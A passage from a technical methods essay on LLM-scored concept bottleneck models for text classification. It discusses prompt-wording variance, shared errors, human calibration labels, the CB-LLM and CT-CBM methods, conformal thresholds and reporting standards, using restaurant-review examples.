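With 50 texts and a chance agreement of 0.5, one changed answer moves κ by 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. Two changed answers would trigger a warning and three would stop the project, but ordinary variation between runs could easily change that many. It would be better to base the threshold on how much the answers vary between two runs with the same setup, as with the probe reviews.

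Some of the protocol's rules for combining scores also need adapting. The protocol takes the median of repeated ratings, but a near-tie can change the median just as it can change a written rating, so the mean is safer. The protocol also standardizes each prompt's scores before averaging across prompts, which removes shifts between wordings. A bottleneck that does this has to save each prompt's mean and standard deviation from the training data and use them to standardize the scores of new reviews.

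### Errors that all the prompts share

Averaging works only on errors that differ between calls. If every wording leads the model to overrate a review by b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + wording / P + run / (P × S)

With b = 0.1 and the variances from the example, this is 0.022 for one call and 0.013 for four wordings. Adding more wordings cannot bring it below 0.010.

The variance analysis can't detect an error that all the wordings share. If all four wordings lead the model to take sarcastic praise for fast service literally, the sarcastic reviews get consistently low scores for slow service, and the analysis attributes those scores to real differences between the texts.

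Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on average. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the distance between models' and people's judgments as an angle, where 90 degrees means the two are unrelated. Going from one model to five reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees, but in one case it was still about 80 degrees. The models' judgments shared a pattern that people's did not, and averaging more models only estimated that pattern more precisely.

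Finding a shared error requires human labels. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, using the same definitions as the model. For 800 reviews, that means labeling 40 to 80. If 5% of reviews complain about slow service, a random sample of that size would contain only about two to four such complaints, far too few to estimate how many the model misses. Researchers can get a better sample by including extra reviews with high or uncertain scores, then giving those reviews less weight in the analysis to correct for oversampling. They can also use the labels to correct regression weights with the method of Ludwig and colleagues, whose formula for biased weights appeared in the previous section.

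The simplest correction fits a line to the human scores:

corrected score = a + c × (average model score)

Refitting a linear predictor would absorb this correction like any other change of scale, so the correction's benefit is to the explanation, where a corrected 0.5 should roughly match what a person would call 0.5. If the model gives a sarcastic complaint and real praise the same score, the correction can't separate them. There is little evidence on how much it improves a text bottleneck in practice.

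### Replacing the prompted model

A fixed local model can supply the concept scores without any prompt at the time of use. CB-LLM, which Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, introduced, builds one in several steps:

1. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as positive and negative reviews.
2. An embedding model turns each concept and each text into a list of numbers, and their dot product becomes the initial concept score.
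3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's label.
4. A small language model such as RoBERTa or GPT-2, with a concept layer on top, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the concept layer.

This method is fast enough to score hundreds of thousands of texts. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas labeling only 1,000 texts with Llama 3 8B took 8.8 hours. On a set of Yelp reviews, its accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

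The correction in the third step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it works by putting the label into the concept scores, which undermines the explanations. Suppose the true label of the restaurant review from the first section is positive. If "slow service" is a concept for negative reviews, its training score becomes zero, even though the reviewer mentions a long wait. The concept layer therefore learns partly to predict the label, and the scores it gives to matching concepts partly reflect that prediction. An explanation from such a model may hide the mixed evidence that a user wants to see.

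The initial scores have their own limits. Embedding similarity measures how closely two texts are related, so a review that praises fast service may score fairly high on "slow service". The concept's wording still matters because a paraphrase has a different embedding, but the wording has its effect only once, before training.

CT-CBM, from Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, gets its labels from a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model lists the topics in each text, and a clustering program groups similar topics into concepts. A concept counts as present if the text contains one of its topics. The method then looks for a direction in a classifier's internal representation f(x) that separates texts with the concept from those without it:

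direction = average f(x) with the concept − average f(x) without it

To decide which concepts to keep, the method multiplies each concept's importance for the prediction by an "identifiability" score. Identifiability is the F1 score for detecting the concept along its direction, with the median text as the cut-off.

The identifiability score measures how well the detector has learned the small model's own labels, so it can be high even when those labels are wrong. The median cut-off also disadvantages rare concepts, because it always marks about half of the texts as containing the concept. If 5% of reviews complain about slow service, even a perfect ranking produces nine false detections for every correct one, and an F1 of only 0.18. The method could easily drop an important complaint because few people make it.

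Both systems give the same text the same score every time, as long as the hardware, software and batching stay fixed. But they inherit the errors in their training labels, and retraining them with a different random seed can change the scores.

A compromise is to average a prompted model's scores over several wordings for the training texts, check a sample against human labels, and train a local model on the averages. With four wordings, 800 reviews and ten concepts, this takes 32,000 calls to the prompted model, and later reviews need none. Tan and colleagues' system, which learned from ChatGPT's labels, shows that the general approach works. The local model would still reproduce any error that the wordings share.

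### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps an average error below a chosen limit. Li and Huai apply one to concept labels for images. An object detector looks for each candidate concept, and the method keeps those whose confidence is at least 1 − λ. It then chooses the smallest λ for which

average loss on N calibration images ≤ α − (1 − α) / N

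where α is the limit. With α = 0.10 and 500 images, the average loss must be at most 0.0982. The small margin allows for the limited size of the calibration set.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. With text, this assumption would fail if someone calibrated the threshold with one prompt or model and then used another. The new scores could run higher or lower, and the guarantee would no longer hold at the old threshold. Every change of wording, scale or model snapshot would need a new calibration.

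The guarantee also covers only the losses that Li and Huai chose. Their three losses favor concepts that match the image better than other classes' concepts do, that represent the whole candidate list, and that differ from one another. None directly measures whether a concept is present in the image. For slow service, a more useful loss would be the share of complaints that the threshold misses, but measuring that again requires human labels.

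### What to record

Other people can check or repeat concept scores only if they know how the program produced them. Even a setting that looks minor can matter. When Camuffo and colleagues switched GPT-5 from low to high reasoning on the same comparison, its average score rose from 54.57 to 65.00 out of 100. A report on a bottleneck should therefore include:

- **Prompt:** the full text, including system instructions, concept definitions, examples, the order of the options and any other texts or concepts in the same query. It should also list the other wordings that the builders tried, so that readers can tell whether they picked the one with the most appealing weights.
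- **Scale:** the permitted values, what each one means and how the program rescales them.
- **Readout:** the written rating or the exact tokens and formula, the rule for combining several calls, and the treatment of answers that the program can't parse.
- **Settings:** temperature, seed, reasoning level and output limits, plus precision, batch size and hardware for a local model.
- **Snapshot:** the provider and the exact model version, or a hash of the files for a local copy.
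- **Date:** when each call ran, since an API can change under the same name.
- **Raw outputs:** the complete answer to every call, with token probabilities where available. With these, someone can later apply a different readout or find a parsing error without querying a model that may no longer exist.
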